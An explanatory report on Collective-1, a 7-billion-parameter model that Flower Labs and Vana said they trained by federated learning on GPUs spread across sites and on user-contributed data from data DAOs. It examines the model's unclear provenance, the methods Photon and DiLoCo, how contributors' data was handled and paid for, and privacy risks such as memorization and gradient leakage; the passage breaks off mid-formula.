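# Collective-1: the distributed language model of Flower Labs and Vana

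## What was Collective-1, and what is known about it?

Collective-1 was a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that the startups Flower Labs and Vana announced in March 2025. Its size was 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which was small even then. It drew attention because the companies reportedly trained it on chips scattered around the world instead of in one building, and because part of the training text reportedly came from private data, such as social media messages, that people had chosen to contribute.

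Developers usually pre-train a model (teach it to predict text from an enormous collection of writing) inside a single data center, where large numbers of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, exchange intermediate results at every step. Links inside a data center typically carry 100 to 400 gigabits a second, while links between distant regions carry 0.8 to 40, according to *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Flower Labs and three universities. Distributed training, which here means training one model at several distant sites over ordinary internet links, therefore depends on the sites communicating far less often. Flower and its academic partners built the Photon system for this. It uses federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of the data.

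Collective-1's data also came from an unusual source. While most developers gather text from the public web, Vana's users obtain copies of their own data from the platforms that hold it and pool them in data DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations), groups whose members vote on how to use the pooled data. Because Vana promised contributors a stake in the resulting models, it billed Collective-1 as the first "user-owned foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

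### The two companies

Daniel Beutel and Taner Topal created Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. They founded Flower Labs with Nic Lane, a professor of machine learning systems at Cambridge who had previously headed Samsung's AI center there. The startup accelerator Y Combinator lists Nokia, Porsche and the browser maker Brave among the framework's users. Those firms mostly want to improve models on sensitive data that they cannot pool. Pre-training a language model is much more demanding, and Flower worked on it with a Cambridge laboratory. In March 2024, Lane, Sani and Iacob (2024) presented a federated model with 1.3 billion parameters in *Introducing FlowerLLM*. They said it beat Google DeepMind's previous record by more than a factor of three. Wired calls the company Flower AI, and later coverage uses both names.

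Vana is a network for personal data that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. It grew out of a class project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*. Anna Kazlauskas is a co-founder and the chief executive of Open Data Labs, the company that develops the network. She studied computer science and economics at MIT and mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum in her dorm room in 2015, according to a CoinDesk speaker biography, *Anna Kazlauskas*. In a 2025 CoinDesk interview, also titled *Anna Kazlauskas*, she said that Flower came to Collective-1 "from the training side and the algorithm side" and that Vana brought the data.

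### From the announcement to Wired

A week before the partners named any model, Flower Labs published *Using Vana and Flower Together*, a guide for developers. It explains how someone could run a training job on data DAOs: prepare each DAO as a training site, set up a server to merge the updates, start the job, then pay the contributors. It mentions foundation models as one of several possibilities. It also lists remaining problems, including choosing a model architecture, setting the training parameters and handling flaws in user-uploaded data. It would be odd to leave these open if a model trained on Vana's data was already close to finished.

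The announcement followed on 26 March 2025, according to *From the Foundation*, Vana's index of its posts. Vana wrote that the two companies were "joining forces to create" Collective-1 and would launch "this initiative" at the Flower AI Summit, held in London and online on 26 and 27 March. Most of the text is about the future. Users were contributing data that "can then be used to train" the model, and Lane promised that "now with Vana we will demonstrate" what a user-owned model could do. Vana also wrote that Flower had already trained models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GPUs around the world. A press-release version, Newswire's *Vana and Flower Labs Partner to Build the World's First User-Owned AI Model*, puts some of the promises in the present tense. In it, Collective-1 "enhances cognitive capabilities", while Vana's page predicted that it would.

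The Summit program that Flower Labs posted listed a talk by Kazlauskas on "User-Owned Foundation Models" and a "FlowerLLM Update" by Lane. Kazlauskas then gave figures for the model in a post on X: 7 billion parameters, "using private data from 1M+ users on Vana", with a goal of 100 million users. The post's ID number, which X bases on the time of posting, dates it to shortly after midnight in London on 28 March, a few hours after the Summit closed. Raymond relayed the figures to readers of the crypto research firm Delphi Digital in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*. Kazlauskas's wording leaves open whether the partners had already used that data or were going to.

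On 30 April 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that Collective-1 had been trained. This was the first substantial account from outside the two companies, and it described a trained model rather than a plan. The article named Photon as the training system and X, Reddit and Telegram as sources of the private data. It also described Flower's plans for models of 30 and 100 billion parameters and included comments from outside experts, among them Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. CSET's *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* (2025), a notice with the same title as the article, summarizes the central claim, that the model was built with globally dispersed GPUs and "both public and private data sources".

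Other outlets repeated the news and added little. A notice from the venture fund Mozilla Ventures under the same title (2025) called Collective-1 the first "decentralized and user owned" language model. Coinlive, a crypto news site, repeated the size, the three platforms and the plans for larger models, but wrote that the model "operates on" GPUs in many places. That blurs the distinction between training the model, which Wired reported on, and running it. CoinDesk took the Wired coverage as a sign that decentralized AI was reaching the mainstream. None of these pieces contains a measurement of the model or an account from someone who had used it.

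### A new model, or an old one trained further?

On 26 March the partners were going to create a model, and on 30 April Wired reported that they had one. The record doesn't show how they made it. They could have pre-trained a new model in those five weeks, using Vana's data from the beginning. Or they could have continued training Flower's existing 7-billion-parameter model on the private data, which companies do routinely and which takes far less computing.

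Flower's history makes the second possibility easy to believe. In *Photon*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper and appeared nine days after the Wired article, Sani, Iacob and Lane (2025) dated the company's 7-billion-parameter model to October 2024, five months before the partnership. They had tested Photon on C4 and The Pile, two large public text collections. If Flower added contributed messages to a model with that background, the result would match Wired's description of public and private data. Sani and colleagues also reported a run in progress at 13 billion parameters, using web text, Python code, mathematics and synthetic text, but no user data. They went through Flower's training runs one by one (their date of March 2023 for the 1.3-billion model looks like a slip for 2024) and mentioned neither Collective-1 nor Vana. The omission is weak evidence against a fresh 7-billion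 run, since the post was written to promote a conference paper, but such a run on a new kind of data would have been natural to include.

Time alone does not rule out a new run, since five weeks could have been enough. Sani and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter model in Photon's tests took about 96 hours to reach a chosen level of accuracy over links of 10 gigabits a second, though reaching that level is not the same as finishing a model for release.

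The Reddit data is harder to fit in. From 22 to 24 April, members of a Reddit data DAO voted on whether to license part of their dataset for training Collective-1, and 99.4% of the token-weighted vote was in favor. The proposal, rDataDAO's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)*, described Flower as still "building" the model and listed finalizing the license and delivering the dataset as next steps. Six days after the vote ended, Wired reported a trained model with Reddit among its sources. The Reddit text may have come from somewhere else on Vana's network, or Flower may have received it before the formal vote. If it arrived after 24 April, a short period of further training would fit into the remaining days much more easily than pre-training from scratch.

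The one explicit statement to the contrary is in SCB 10X's *Model Ownership* (2025), the venture firm's September write-up of a conference talk by Kazlauskas. It describes Collective-1 as "trained from scratch" on text that users had contributed through Vana's data DAOs. It mentions no public text, so it conflicts with Wired on the training data, and it also goes further than Wired on the training method. However, the passage is the firm's paraphrase, and the nearby quotation from Kazlauskas is about decentralized pre-training in general.

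Without an actual token count, we can't tell whether the users could have supplied enough text to train the model. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or some 140 billion tokens for a model of this size. In March 2025 Vana counted "tens of millions" of data points on its network, including sleep records, locations and car telemetry. Even if there were 90 million data points and all of them were text, they would have to average more than 1,500 tokens each. But Vana didn't define "data point" in its announcement, and one might be a single message or a person's whole comment history. SCB 10X reported that Vana's target was 450 trillion tokens from 100 million users, or 4.5 million tokens per person. At that rate, the million users in Kazlauskas's post would have provided about thirty times what the model needed.

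No source establishes whether Collective-1 was a new training run. The model sizes and dates suggest that it was Flower's existing model with further training on contributed data, but neither company has confirmed this in its published material. The name may also have referred to a program before it referred to a finished model. On 8 May, a week after Wired's article, CoinDesk still described a collaboration "to build" Collective-1, as did the undated notes to *Why Federated Learning AI is the Key*, an episode of the Vana-sponsored podcast The People's AI with Lane. Interviewers use such phrases loosely, though, and Kazlauskas spoke of the model in the present tense to CoinDesk.

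### What the companies published, and what they did not

We found no downloadable weights (the trained parameters), model card or technical report for Collective-1. A model card is a short document in which a developer usually states a model's training data, intended uses and test results. The table lists the few available facts alongside those that such documents would normally provide.

| Item | What is public |
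|---|---|
| Size | 7 billion parameters, from Kazlauskas's post and Wired |
| Training system | Photon, on GPUs in several places, from Wired |
| Number and location of sites | None found |
| Private data | More than a million users, from Kazlauskas's post; X, Reddit and Telegram, from Wired |
| Public data | Wired reported that there was some; no list of collections found |
| Number of training tokens | None found |
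| Share of private data | None found |
| Dates of the training run | None found |
| Benchmark scores | None found |
| Weights, model card, technical report | None found |

Such material would most likely appear on Flower's own pages. The company releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but Flower Labs' *Flower Model Documentation*, in a 2026 copy, lists Lizzy 7B, an assistant model for British users, as the first it has documented. As of September 2026, Flower Labs' *Leading Decentralized LLM Research* lists Photon and several related studies, but nothing on Collective-1. The company's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, *Flower Labs*, held 16 datasets in late 2025, none named for Vana or Collective-1. By June 2026, Lane's speaker biography, London Tech Week's *Nic Lane*, presented Lizzy as Flower's latest achievement.

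Members of the Reddit DAO had voted on a proposal that described Collective-1 as "open-source", but without the missing weights, outsiders cannot confirm the model's size, test its abilities or look for traces of the contributed messages. In published experiments on Photon, the training system, Sani and colleagues found that their federated models, up to 7 billion parameters, predicted text better than models they had trained conventionally. Those experiments did not test whether private data from Vana's users improved a model, which was the main claim the partners had made for Collective-1.

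## How can a model be trained on computers spread across the internet?

Training a language model takes a very large number of small corrections. At each step, the model predicts the next words in a batch of text, the software calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error (the gradient), and an optimizer adjusts the parameters. One GPU can't process enough text alone, so developers copy the model onto many GPUs and give each copy a different slice of the batch. The GPUs must average their gradients before each update to keep the copies identical. For a model of 7 billion parameters, that means exchanging billions of numbers every few seconds for days or weeks.

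The most common way to share gradients between machines is to pass them around a ring. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024), their first report on Photon, explains that the speed of this method depends on the slowest connection in the ring. A single slow link between continents would therefore hold up every GPU.

### One federated round

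Federated training avoids this by letting each site take many steps alone. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 for phones whose data stayed on the device. A round goes as follows:

1. A server sends the current model to every participating site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps, often several hundred, without any contact with the others.
3. Each site returns the difference between the model it received and the model it ended with. (It sends numbers instead of text, which does not by itself make the text private.)
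4. The server averages the differences, updates the shared model and starts the next round.

The update in the last step is:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/K) · Σ(θ(t) − θk(t))

Here θ(t) denotes the shared model's parameters at the start of round t, and θ(t+1) denotes them at the start of the next round. Site k's parameters after its H local steps are θk(t), and the sum Σ runs over all K sites. The outer learning rate, η, sets how far the shared model moves.

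Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and four sites move it to 0.42, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.48. The average difference is 0.06, so with η = 1 the new value is 0.44, which is the mean of the four. With η = 0.7 the server moves only part of the way, to 0.458.

The averaged difference, Δ(t), works much like a gradient, so the server can also use it in a more elaborate "outer" optimizer. An optimizer with momentum keeps a running total, m(t) = β · m(t−1) + Δ(t), and subtracts η · m(t) from the shared model. β, often 0.9, sets how much of the previous total carries over. Momentum amplifies changes that recur from round to round and dampens those that keep reversing.

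### What this does for bandwidth and memory

An illustrative calculation shows how much communication time the local steps save. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes about 112 seconds each way, or 224 seconds for the round trip. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the site exchanges the model after every step, it spends about 96% of its time on communication. If it exchanges the model every 500 steps, it computes for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and the share falls to about 4%.

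In the Photon paper, Sani and colleagues state as a general rule that a site that takes H steps between exchanges needs at least 1/H of the bandwidth it would need if it exchanged updates after every step, for the same communication time. With H = 500, a link of 0.8 gigabits a second could replace a 400-gigabit data-center link. This doesn't count any extra steps the model needs because the sites exchange updates less often.

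Common training setups need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes at every site, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. At 100 billion parameters, the largest size in Flower's plans, each site would need 1.6 terabytes, or at least twenty such GPUs, not counting memory for the intermediate results of the calculation. Software can divide this load among GPUs within a site, but only if fast links connect them. So unless the model itself is split between sites, "GPUs around the world" has to mean small clusters, because home computers have too little memory for models of these sizes.

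### Google's DiLoCo and DiPaCo

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) showed that language models can still be trained well with very long rounds. The sites normally took 500 steps between exchanges, and the models had 60 to 400 million parameters. Each site used AdamW, a standard optimizer, and the server used Nesterov momentum.

In the main test, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model to a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. A conventional run with the same amount of computing and text reached 15.30, even though its workers exchanged gradients at every step. Both runs continued from a partly trained model, but starting DiLoCo from random parameters raised its perplexity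 by only about 0.1.

DiLoCo saved time but used computing less efficiently. A single worker that took eight times as many steps used as much computing as eight DiLoCo workers and reached a better perplexity, 14.72 compared with 15.02, but needed eight times as long. Increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 used eight times the computing and improved perplexity only to 14.96.

DiLoCo still required every site to hold the whole model. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by building the model from interchangeable modules. Its largest design had two levels of 16 modules each. A "path" through the model used one module from each level, which gave 256 possible paths of 150 million parameters each. A router assigned each document to a path based on the document's first 32 tokens, so a site needed only the parameters and documents for its own path. Sites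 whose paths shared a module used DiLoCo to combine their changes to it.

The 256 paths together matched a conventional model of 1.3 billion parameters in 45% less time, once the researchers let the router choose a new path every 64 tokens during use and stopped training early on paths that began to overfit. But each of the 256 sites had one-eighth as many devices as the conventional run, so training all paths at once would take 32 times the hardware. The paths also processed much more text in total. Douillard and colleagues assumed that computing power was plentiful and communication limited, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic at the time.

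### Photon

Photon is closer to DiLoCo than to DiPaCo, since each site trains the whole model. Much of its contribution is the software needed to run such a federation. A central program, the aggregator, manages the rounds. At each site, a client program trains the model on text from a data source that only it can read. The client also checks how fast the links between its own GPUs are. If they are fast, it trains conventionally across the GPUs. Otherwise, it runs a smaller federation within the site and averages those results before sending them to the aggregator.

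Sites can return their updates to a central server, send them directly to one another or pass them around a ring. The ring moves the least data per site but fails if a site drops out. With a central server, training can continue despite dropouts, and a server is the only choice if privacy rules forbid sites from contacting each other.

The paper's eleven authors all listed the University of Cambridge first, and four of them, including Sani and Lane, also listed Flower Labs. Dongqi Cai (Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications) and Zexi Li (Zhejiang University) had second affiliations in China. Flower Labs paid for the computing. The team released about 16,000 lines of code under the Apache 2.0 license, with scripts that train a 125-million-parameter model on a single GPU. Outsiders can try the method cheaply at that size, but repeating the 7-billion-parameter run would take 32 high-end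 GPUs for days.

For that run, Sani and colleagues used sites in Utah, Texas, Quebec and the Indian state of Maharashtra, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and put the aggregator in England. The sites trained on randomly divided parts of C4 and exchanged updates every 500 steps. For comparison, the team trained conventional models with settings from MPT, a family of open models by the company MosaicML.

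| Model | Federation | Perplexity: Photon / conventional | Hours to the same perplexity: Photon / conventional | Of which computing: Photon / conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8 clients, 2 or 4 GPUs each | 20.1 / 23.2 | 18.0 / 26.7 | 18.0 / 6.5 |
| 3 billion | 4 clients, 4 GPUs each | 15.7 / 18.2 | 25.2 / 56.6 | 25.1 / 16.1 |
| 7 billion | 4 clients, 8 GPUs each | 13.8 / 16.6 | 95.6 / 147.9 | 95.5 / 50.7 |

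The team estimated the training times from measured computing speeds and an assumed 10-gigabit link for both methods. In the 7-billion run, a round took more than four hours, so there were only about 22 exchanges in four days. The conventional run would have spent 97 hours on communication. The estimate probably overstates the conventional run's total time somewhat, because it adds computing and communication times together, while conventional training software usually overlaps part of them.

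Photon's speed advantage depends on a slow link between GPUs. To reach the same perplexity, it needed 1.9 times as many hours of computing as conventional training on equivalent hardware. If communication time shrinks in proportion to bandwidth, as the team's formula assumes, the conventional run of the 7-billion-parameter model would match Photon's time at about 22 gigabits a second. At 100 gigabits, an ordinary speed inside a data center, it would finish in about 60 hours, compared with Photon's 96. Photon is therefore useful for GPUs that can't be connected by fast links, but a company with enough GPUs in one building would train faster without it.

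The perplexity results are harder to interpret. Sani and colleagues report that Photon's models did better with the same computational resources, and they suggest that averaging adds noise that helps the models generalize. This seems inconsistent with Photon needing almost twice the computing to reach a given perplexity. The batch sizes may explain the discrepancy. Each of the four sites processed 1,024 sequences per step, while the conventional run processed 1,024 in total. If the team compared the models after the same number of steps, Photon's had trained on four times as much text.

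The 7-billion-parameter model was also not very capable. It scored 26.3% on MMLU, a broad exam with four answers per question, on which guessing gives 25%. It did better on simpler tests of common sense, but the team compared those results only with Photon's smaller models, so the scores don't show whether federated training helped or hurt. After publication, the team corrected its figures for GPU efficiency, one of which had implied that the chips ran at 112% of their maximum. The corrected figures for the 7-billion runs are about 7% of the maximum for Photon and 10.5% for conventional training. The correction doesn't change the perplexities or training times, but both runs evidently had a lot of room for better engineering.

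### Does Photon improve on Google's approach?

Lane told Wired that Photon improves on DiLoCo. The Photon paper supports this with a comparison at 125 million parameters, in which Photon reached a perplexity of 35 in about half the time with two, four and eight clients. With four clients, Photon took 9,516 seconds and DiLoCo took 19,033.

For that test, Photon used plain averaging (η = 1, no momentum), small batches of 32 sequences, and a high learning rate that fell slowly. Sani and colleagues found that conventional training broke down with such small batches unless they lowered the learning rate, whereas averaging across sites kept training stable. DiLoCo's momentum didn't suit this setup. With the outer learning rate of 0.7 that Google recommends, DiLoCo's training went wrong early on, so the team used 0.1 instead.

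In Google's DiLoCo experiments, by contrast, Douillard and colleagues got poor results from plain averaging and the best results from Nesterov momentum. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later Google paper, also states that this momentum greatly improves quality. But the two groups trained under very different conditions. Sani and colleagues estimate that Google trained a smaller model on at least 46 billion tokens, while Photon's model was trained on about 2.3 billion.

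A later paper from Lane's group, *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026), helps explain how both could be right. It found that with plain averaging, a learning rate tuned on a small model also works on a larger one if the developer rescales it by fixed rules. With outer momentum, changing the batch size or the number of local steps can mean retuning the inner and outer learning rates together. Sani and colleagues had adjusted DiLoCo's outer rate but kept its momentum fixed at 0.9, so they may not have found its best settings for small batches.

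Lane's claim thus holds for small models trained with small batches. At 7 billion parameters, the team did not test Photon against DiLoCo, and it used the conventional batch size and learning-rate schedule instead of the recipe that had beaten DiLoCo. It did not compare Photon with DiPaCo, which has a clear advantage on memory. DistP supports the claim somewhat better at a larger size. At 823 million parameters, its rules gave a validation loss (the error on text held back from training) 8.1% lower than that of a baseline that followed Google's published advice on learning rates. But by default these experiments used exchanges every 32 steps, far more often than Photon's 500.

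Lane's group has also worked on a weakness in how Photon treats the optimizer, AdamW. AdamW's two running averages help keep training steady, but sending them with the parameters would triple the traffic. In its billion-scale runs, Photon discarded them after each round. This suits sites that come and go, but every site then has to build the averages up again. *DES-LOC*, a method from 2025, lets sites share the averages on a different schedule from the parameters. *DES-LOC* (2025) credits its computing to Flower Labs.

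*MT-DAO* (2025) extends this to optimizers with several kinds of momentum. With one momentum, communication falls by a factor of 1 / (1/Hx + 1/Hu + 1/Hv), where Hx, Hu and Hv are the numbers of steps between exchanges of the parameters, the momentum and the other running average. If sites send all three every 500 steps, they communicate about 167 times less than with an exchange at every step. If they still send the parameters every 500 steps but the two averages only every 2,000, the factor rises to about 333.

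### Slow sites and conflicting data

In the basic scheme, the server waits for every site to finish its H steps. If three sites need an hour and a fourth needs two, the three faster sites are idle half the time. Photon's time estimates are based on identical hardware at every site, so they don't include this waiting time.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo does not wait for every site to finish. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a central program merges the updates once those from a minimum number of sites have arrived, after a short grace period if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. Sites also send the model in fragments and continue computing during the transfer, which avoids sudden peaks in traffic. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reported that mixing faster and slower generations of Google's chips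 did not reduce the model's quality. The project also included a 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions.

Training can succeed even when half the sites drop out of each round. Sani and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with eight clients and made one, four or seven of them drop out in every round. Training failed only with seven missing. With one or four missing, the model took more rounds but ended up at least as good as with all eight after the same amount of text. In the DiLoCo experiments, losing half of all updates at random worsened perplexity by only 2.1%, even when the workers had different kinds of text.

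Sites that train on different kinds of text, such as legal documents and chat messages, pull the model in different directions, a problem often called drift. In the extreme case, one site raises a parameter by 0.4, another lowers it by 0.4, and the changes cancel when averaged. More often the updates are nearly perpendicular, meaning that they neither reinforce nor oppose each other. The average of K perpendicular updates of equal length is 1/√K as long as each one, so it is half as long with four sites and a quarter as long with sixteen. Taking more local steps between exchanges gives the sites more time to move apart. Douillard and colleagues measured this effect with text that they had sorted by similarity and divided among the workers. Going from 50 steps between exchanges to 1,000 worsened perplexity by only 2.9% while cutting communication by a factor of 20.

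Drift matters for user data because Flower's guide for Vana's developers proposed making each data DAO a separate training site. One site might then hold only Reddit comments and another only Telegram messages. In their closest test, run at 125 million parameters, Sani and colleagues gave clients text from four sources: scientific papers, web pages, Wikipedia and books. When all clients took part in every round, training went almost as smoothly as with evenly mixed text, though adding clients sped it up less. When only some took part, progress was more erratic. In the 7-billion-parameter run, each site had a random share of the same web text, so this kind of drift could hardly arise.

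## What did Vana's users contribute, and what did they own?

Kazlauskas compares a data DAO to a labor union. One person's old Reddit comments are worth almost nothing to an AI developer, but a pool large enough to train a model gives its members something to bargain with. The first pool on Vana, the Reddit Data DAO, opened in April 2024, two months after Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google for $60 million. Its organizers suggested that members could sell their data to AI companies, start a rival to Reddit or demand payment from Reddit itself, according to The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data*. In The Cryptonomist's *Reddit data DAO and everything to know about Gen AI model training* (2024), Kazlauskas said that 140,000 people signed up in the first week. Over a million had tried to join, but many had accounts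 that were too new or held too little data.

### From an export to a training set

A contribution starts with a copy of the user's data, which privacy laws often oblige large platforms to provide on request. Vana's *Data Lifecycle Overview* and Vana's *Proof of contribution* describe what happens next. For a Reddit user's messages, the route would be roughly this:

1. The user encrypts the file on their own device, uploads it and registers it on the blockchain. A second layer of encryption uses the DAO's public key, so that the pool can process the file.
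2. The user pays a small fee to have the file checked. The network assigns the job to a validator, a computer with a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is an isolated part of a processor that should keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator.
3. The validator decrypts the file inside the TEE and runs the DAO's own "proof of contribution" script, which gives the data a score from 0 to 1. The blockchain receives a record of the result, but not the text.
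4. The DAO issues tokens according to the score. They carry votes in the DAO and a share in whatever the dataset earns.
5. Another script converts the file into tables that developers can search.
6. A developer asks the DAO for access, pays, and runs a training job on the tables.

The score can cover authenticity, ownership, quality and uniqueness, but each DAO writes its own test. Vana's 2024 documentation used a pool of ChatGPT conversations as an example. The validator compared the uploaded file with a copy from the user's official download link, which made forgery difficult. It then sent a few random conversations to an OpenAI model, which rated their coherence and relevance from 0 to 100. Finally, it turned the whole file into a numerical fingerprint and rejected the file if its fingerprint was too close to an earlier one. In the Reddit DAO's simpler test, members posted a code on their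 profiles to show that they controlled the accounts. Their rewards depended on their karma, the points that Reddit users give each other's posts.

These checks make cheating harder, but they are poor measures of how useful a file is for training. A popular joke can earn more karma than a careful answer. Vana recommends a "model influence function", which should measure how much new information a model gains from a file. In the ChatGPT pool, the function with that name only ran the fingerprint comparison.

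### Did the private data improve the model?

In arguing for private data, Kazlauskas told CoinDesk that companies such as Apple and Google each have only their own data, while users can combine what they have on every platform. In *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, Winn quotes her example of people who pool their Spotify, Reddit and fashion data, which the companies would be unlikely to share with each other. Vana's system can also join records from different DAOs if the records belong to the same digital wallet.

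Collective-1 probably didn't use this advantage. If each DAO were a separate training site, as Flower Labs proposed, nothing in the training data would show that the same person wrote a Reddit comment and a Telegram message. The model would be trained on more kinds of text, but not on the linked records that no single company has.

Mirco Musolesi, a computer scientist at University College London, told Wired that distributed training, if it worked for frontier models, would let developers use sensitive data from fields such as health care and finance without the risks of centralizing it. His argument makes most sense for a hospital or bank that already holds many records and can't hand them over. It fits a data DAO less well, because the DAO collects its members' files before training begins.

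Neither company has published a measurement of what the private data added. Flower could measure this fairly simply by training two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model further on the same number of tokens, one on public text only and the other on a mixture of public and contributed text. A third copy, trained on public conversations, would show whether any improvement came from the private data or just from seeing more chat. This control matters because much of what people write on Reddit and X is already public. The tests would also have to cover more than predicting messages, since almost any model gets better at that after training on messages.

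The same approach could put a value on each pool:

v(i) = L(all pools except i) − L(all pools)

If the validation loss L is 2.08 with all pools and 2.10 without the Telegram pool, Telegram's value is 0.02. But if the Reddit and X pools contain similar text, removing either one changes little, so both seem to add little. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, corrects for this by averaging a pool's effect over every combination of the other pools. This takes 2^n training runs for n pools, so three pools need eight runs and 20 need more than a million. Vana had over 20 live DAOs in April 2025. Flower's guide suggested paying contributors either for how much data they supplied or for how much it helped, but a developer could only estimate how much it helped, and only roughly for individual people.

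### Votes, revenue and weights

When Vana announced Collective-1, it promised that individuals would retain "complete ownership and control over their information". Winn went further and described "proportional ownership" of the models themselves, with a reward every time someone uses one. But a DAO's tokens cover only a share of the dataset, not of the model that someone trains on it. Vana's 2024 documentation described a plan for the model in which a separate DAO would hold the weights, value each person's data and issue tokens specific to the model, which developers would have to spend to use it. Nothing public shows that Collective-1 had such a DAO or token.

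The one documented vote is the Reddit DAO's decision in April 2025 to license part of its dataset. Kazlauskas had told CoinDesk that users could decide what the model was allowed to do, but no such vote is documented. The 99.4% in favor of the license was a share of tokens, and it doesn't measure how many contributors agreed, because token holders can include people who bought their tokens and never contributed data. Not every pool needs to hold a vote. In a guide for developers, Vana wrote that the parties usually agree on access outside the blockchain, for example on Discord, and then the pool's owner grants the permissions.

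In mid-2025, Vana's *Data Access in Detail* assigned 20% of access fees to the network and 80% to the DAO. Under a later version, the DAO's share would be used to buy and destroy ("burn") its own tokens. Burning doesn't pay anyone directly. If a DAO has a million tokens and burns 10,000, a member with 1,000 tokens goes from owning 0.1% of the total to about 0.101%. The member has to sell tokens to make money, and gets more for them only if the price has risen.

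Any payout per person is likely to be small. A hypothetical $100,000 license would leave $80,000 for the DAO, or 57 cents each if 140,000 members shared it equally. Vana put typical payouts across its pools at a few dollars, according to Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025). In its proposal, the Reddit DAO called its agreement with Flower a license sale, but there is no public record of members receiving money from it or from the use of Collective-1.

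Control of the weights matters most in the long run, because whoever has them can copy, change and run the model. A training job on Vana's system produces a file that the developer can download. Once the developer has that file, contributors can no longer control the model through encryption keys or blockchain permissions, and have to rely on a contract. Releasing Collective-1 as open source, as the Reddit proposal envisaged, would make it even harder to pay contributors, because nobody can count and charge for uses of a model that people run privately. To pay contributors for each use, somebody would have to keep the weights private and sell access, as OpenAI does with its main models.

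### Where was the text during training?

Kazlauskas told The Cryptonomist in 2024 that users only "rented" out their data and that it never left a secure environment. In Collective-1, each site would probably have been a DAO's pool of files from thousands of people, rather than one person's laptop. Federated learning keeps the raw data at each site, which seems to offer the same protection Kazlauskas described, but at the level of the pool. Flower's guide allowed these sites to use either TEEs or ordinary processors, depending on how much the parties trusted each other.

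Photon also doesn't require the text and the GPUs to be in the same place. Sani and colleagues designed it to stream text from separate data sources to the machines that train on it. The text might therefore have crossed the internet during training, even though the sites exchanged only model updates.

Vana's tools for training on pooled data were unfinished. In September 2024, a trusted computer could decrypt a DAO's shared data and was supposed to run only code the DAO's members had approved. Only Vana operated this computer, and it acknowledged that it could access the data by installing malicious code or compromising the key. The computer had no GPU, so anyone who wanted to train a larger model had to set up another secure machine and ask the DAO to send it an encrypted copy of the data. The text for a 7-billion-parameter model would therefore have had to leave Vana's computer.

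A newer system was still in development when the partners announced Collective-1. Vana's *Docs 04/11 Update* (2025) introduced guides to it sixteen days later, and in June Vana still described it as a private alpha that selected DAOs were testing. In November 2026, Vana listed confidential jobs on data from several sources as "planned", although this partly refers to a redesign of how the network handles keys. Flower may have had early access or a special arrangement. The "delivery" planned in the Reddit proposal sounds like a transfer to Flower, but it could also have meant permission to use the data where it was stored.

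### What a model can give away

A model can repeat its training files even if the files themselves are kept secret. To predict a rare sequence such as a phone number well, it has to memorize it. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. These included names, phone numbers and chat-room conversations, and some had appeared in only one document. Carlini's group later found that GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of The Pile. Larger models memorized more, as did models trained on the same text many times. Collective-1 was slightly larger than GPT-J, and if Flower trained it repeatedly on a small set of private messages, the risk of it memorizing them would have been higher.

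The updates that sites send can leak text as well. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker with a gradient from a small batch can closely reconstruct the original data by adjusting random data until it produces the same gradient. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warned of such leaks in a 2025 paper on federated learning. Photon's updates would be much harder to reverse. In its 7-billion-parameter test, each update combined the effects of 512,000 sequences (500 steps of 1,024 sequences). An attacker who has the model from before and after a round could still check whether a particular sentence has become suspiciously easy to predict.

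Photon supports optional secure aggregation, which hides each site's update from the server. The sites add random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one site's change to a parameter is 0.08 and another's is 0.04, the first might add 5 and send 5.08, while the second subtracts 5 and sends −4.96. The server can recover only the total, 0.12. Secure aggregation requires extra coordination, especially when a site drops out, and makes it harder to notice a site that sends harmful updates. It also doesn't prevent the finished model from reproducing text it has memorized.

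Differential privacy addresses memorization by limiting how much one person's data can affect the result and adding random noise. A training method M satisfies it if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

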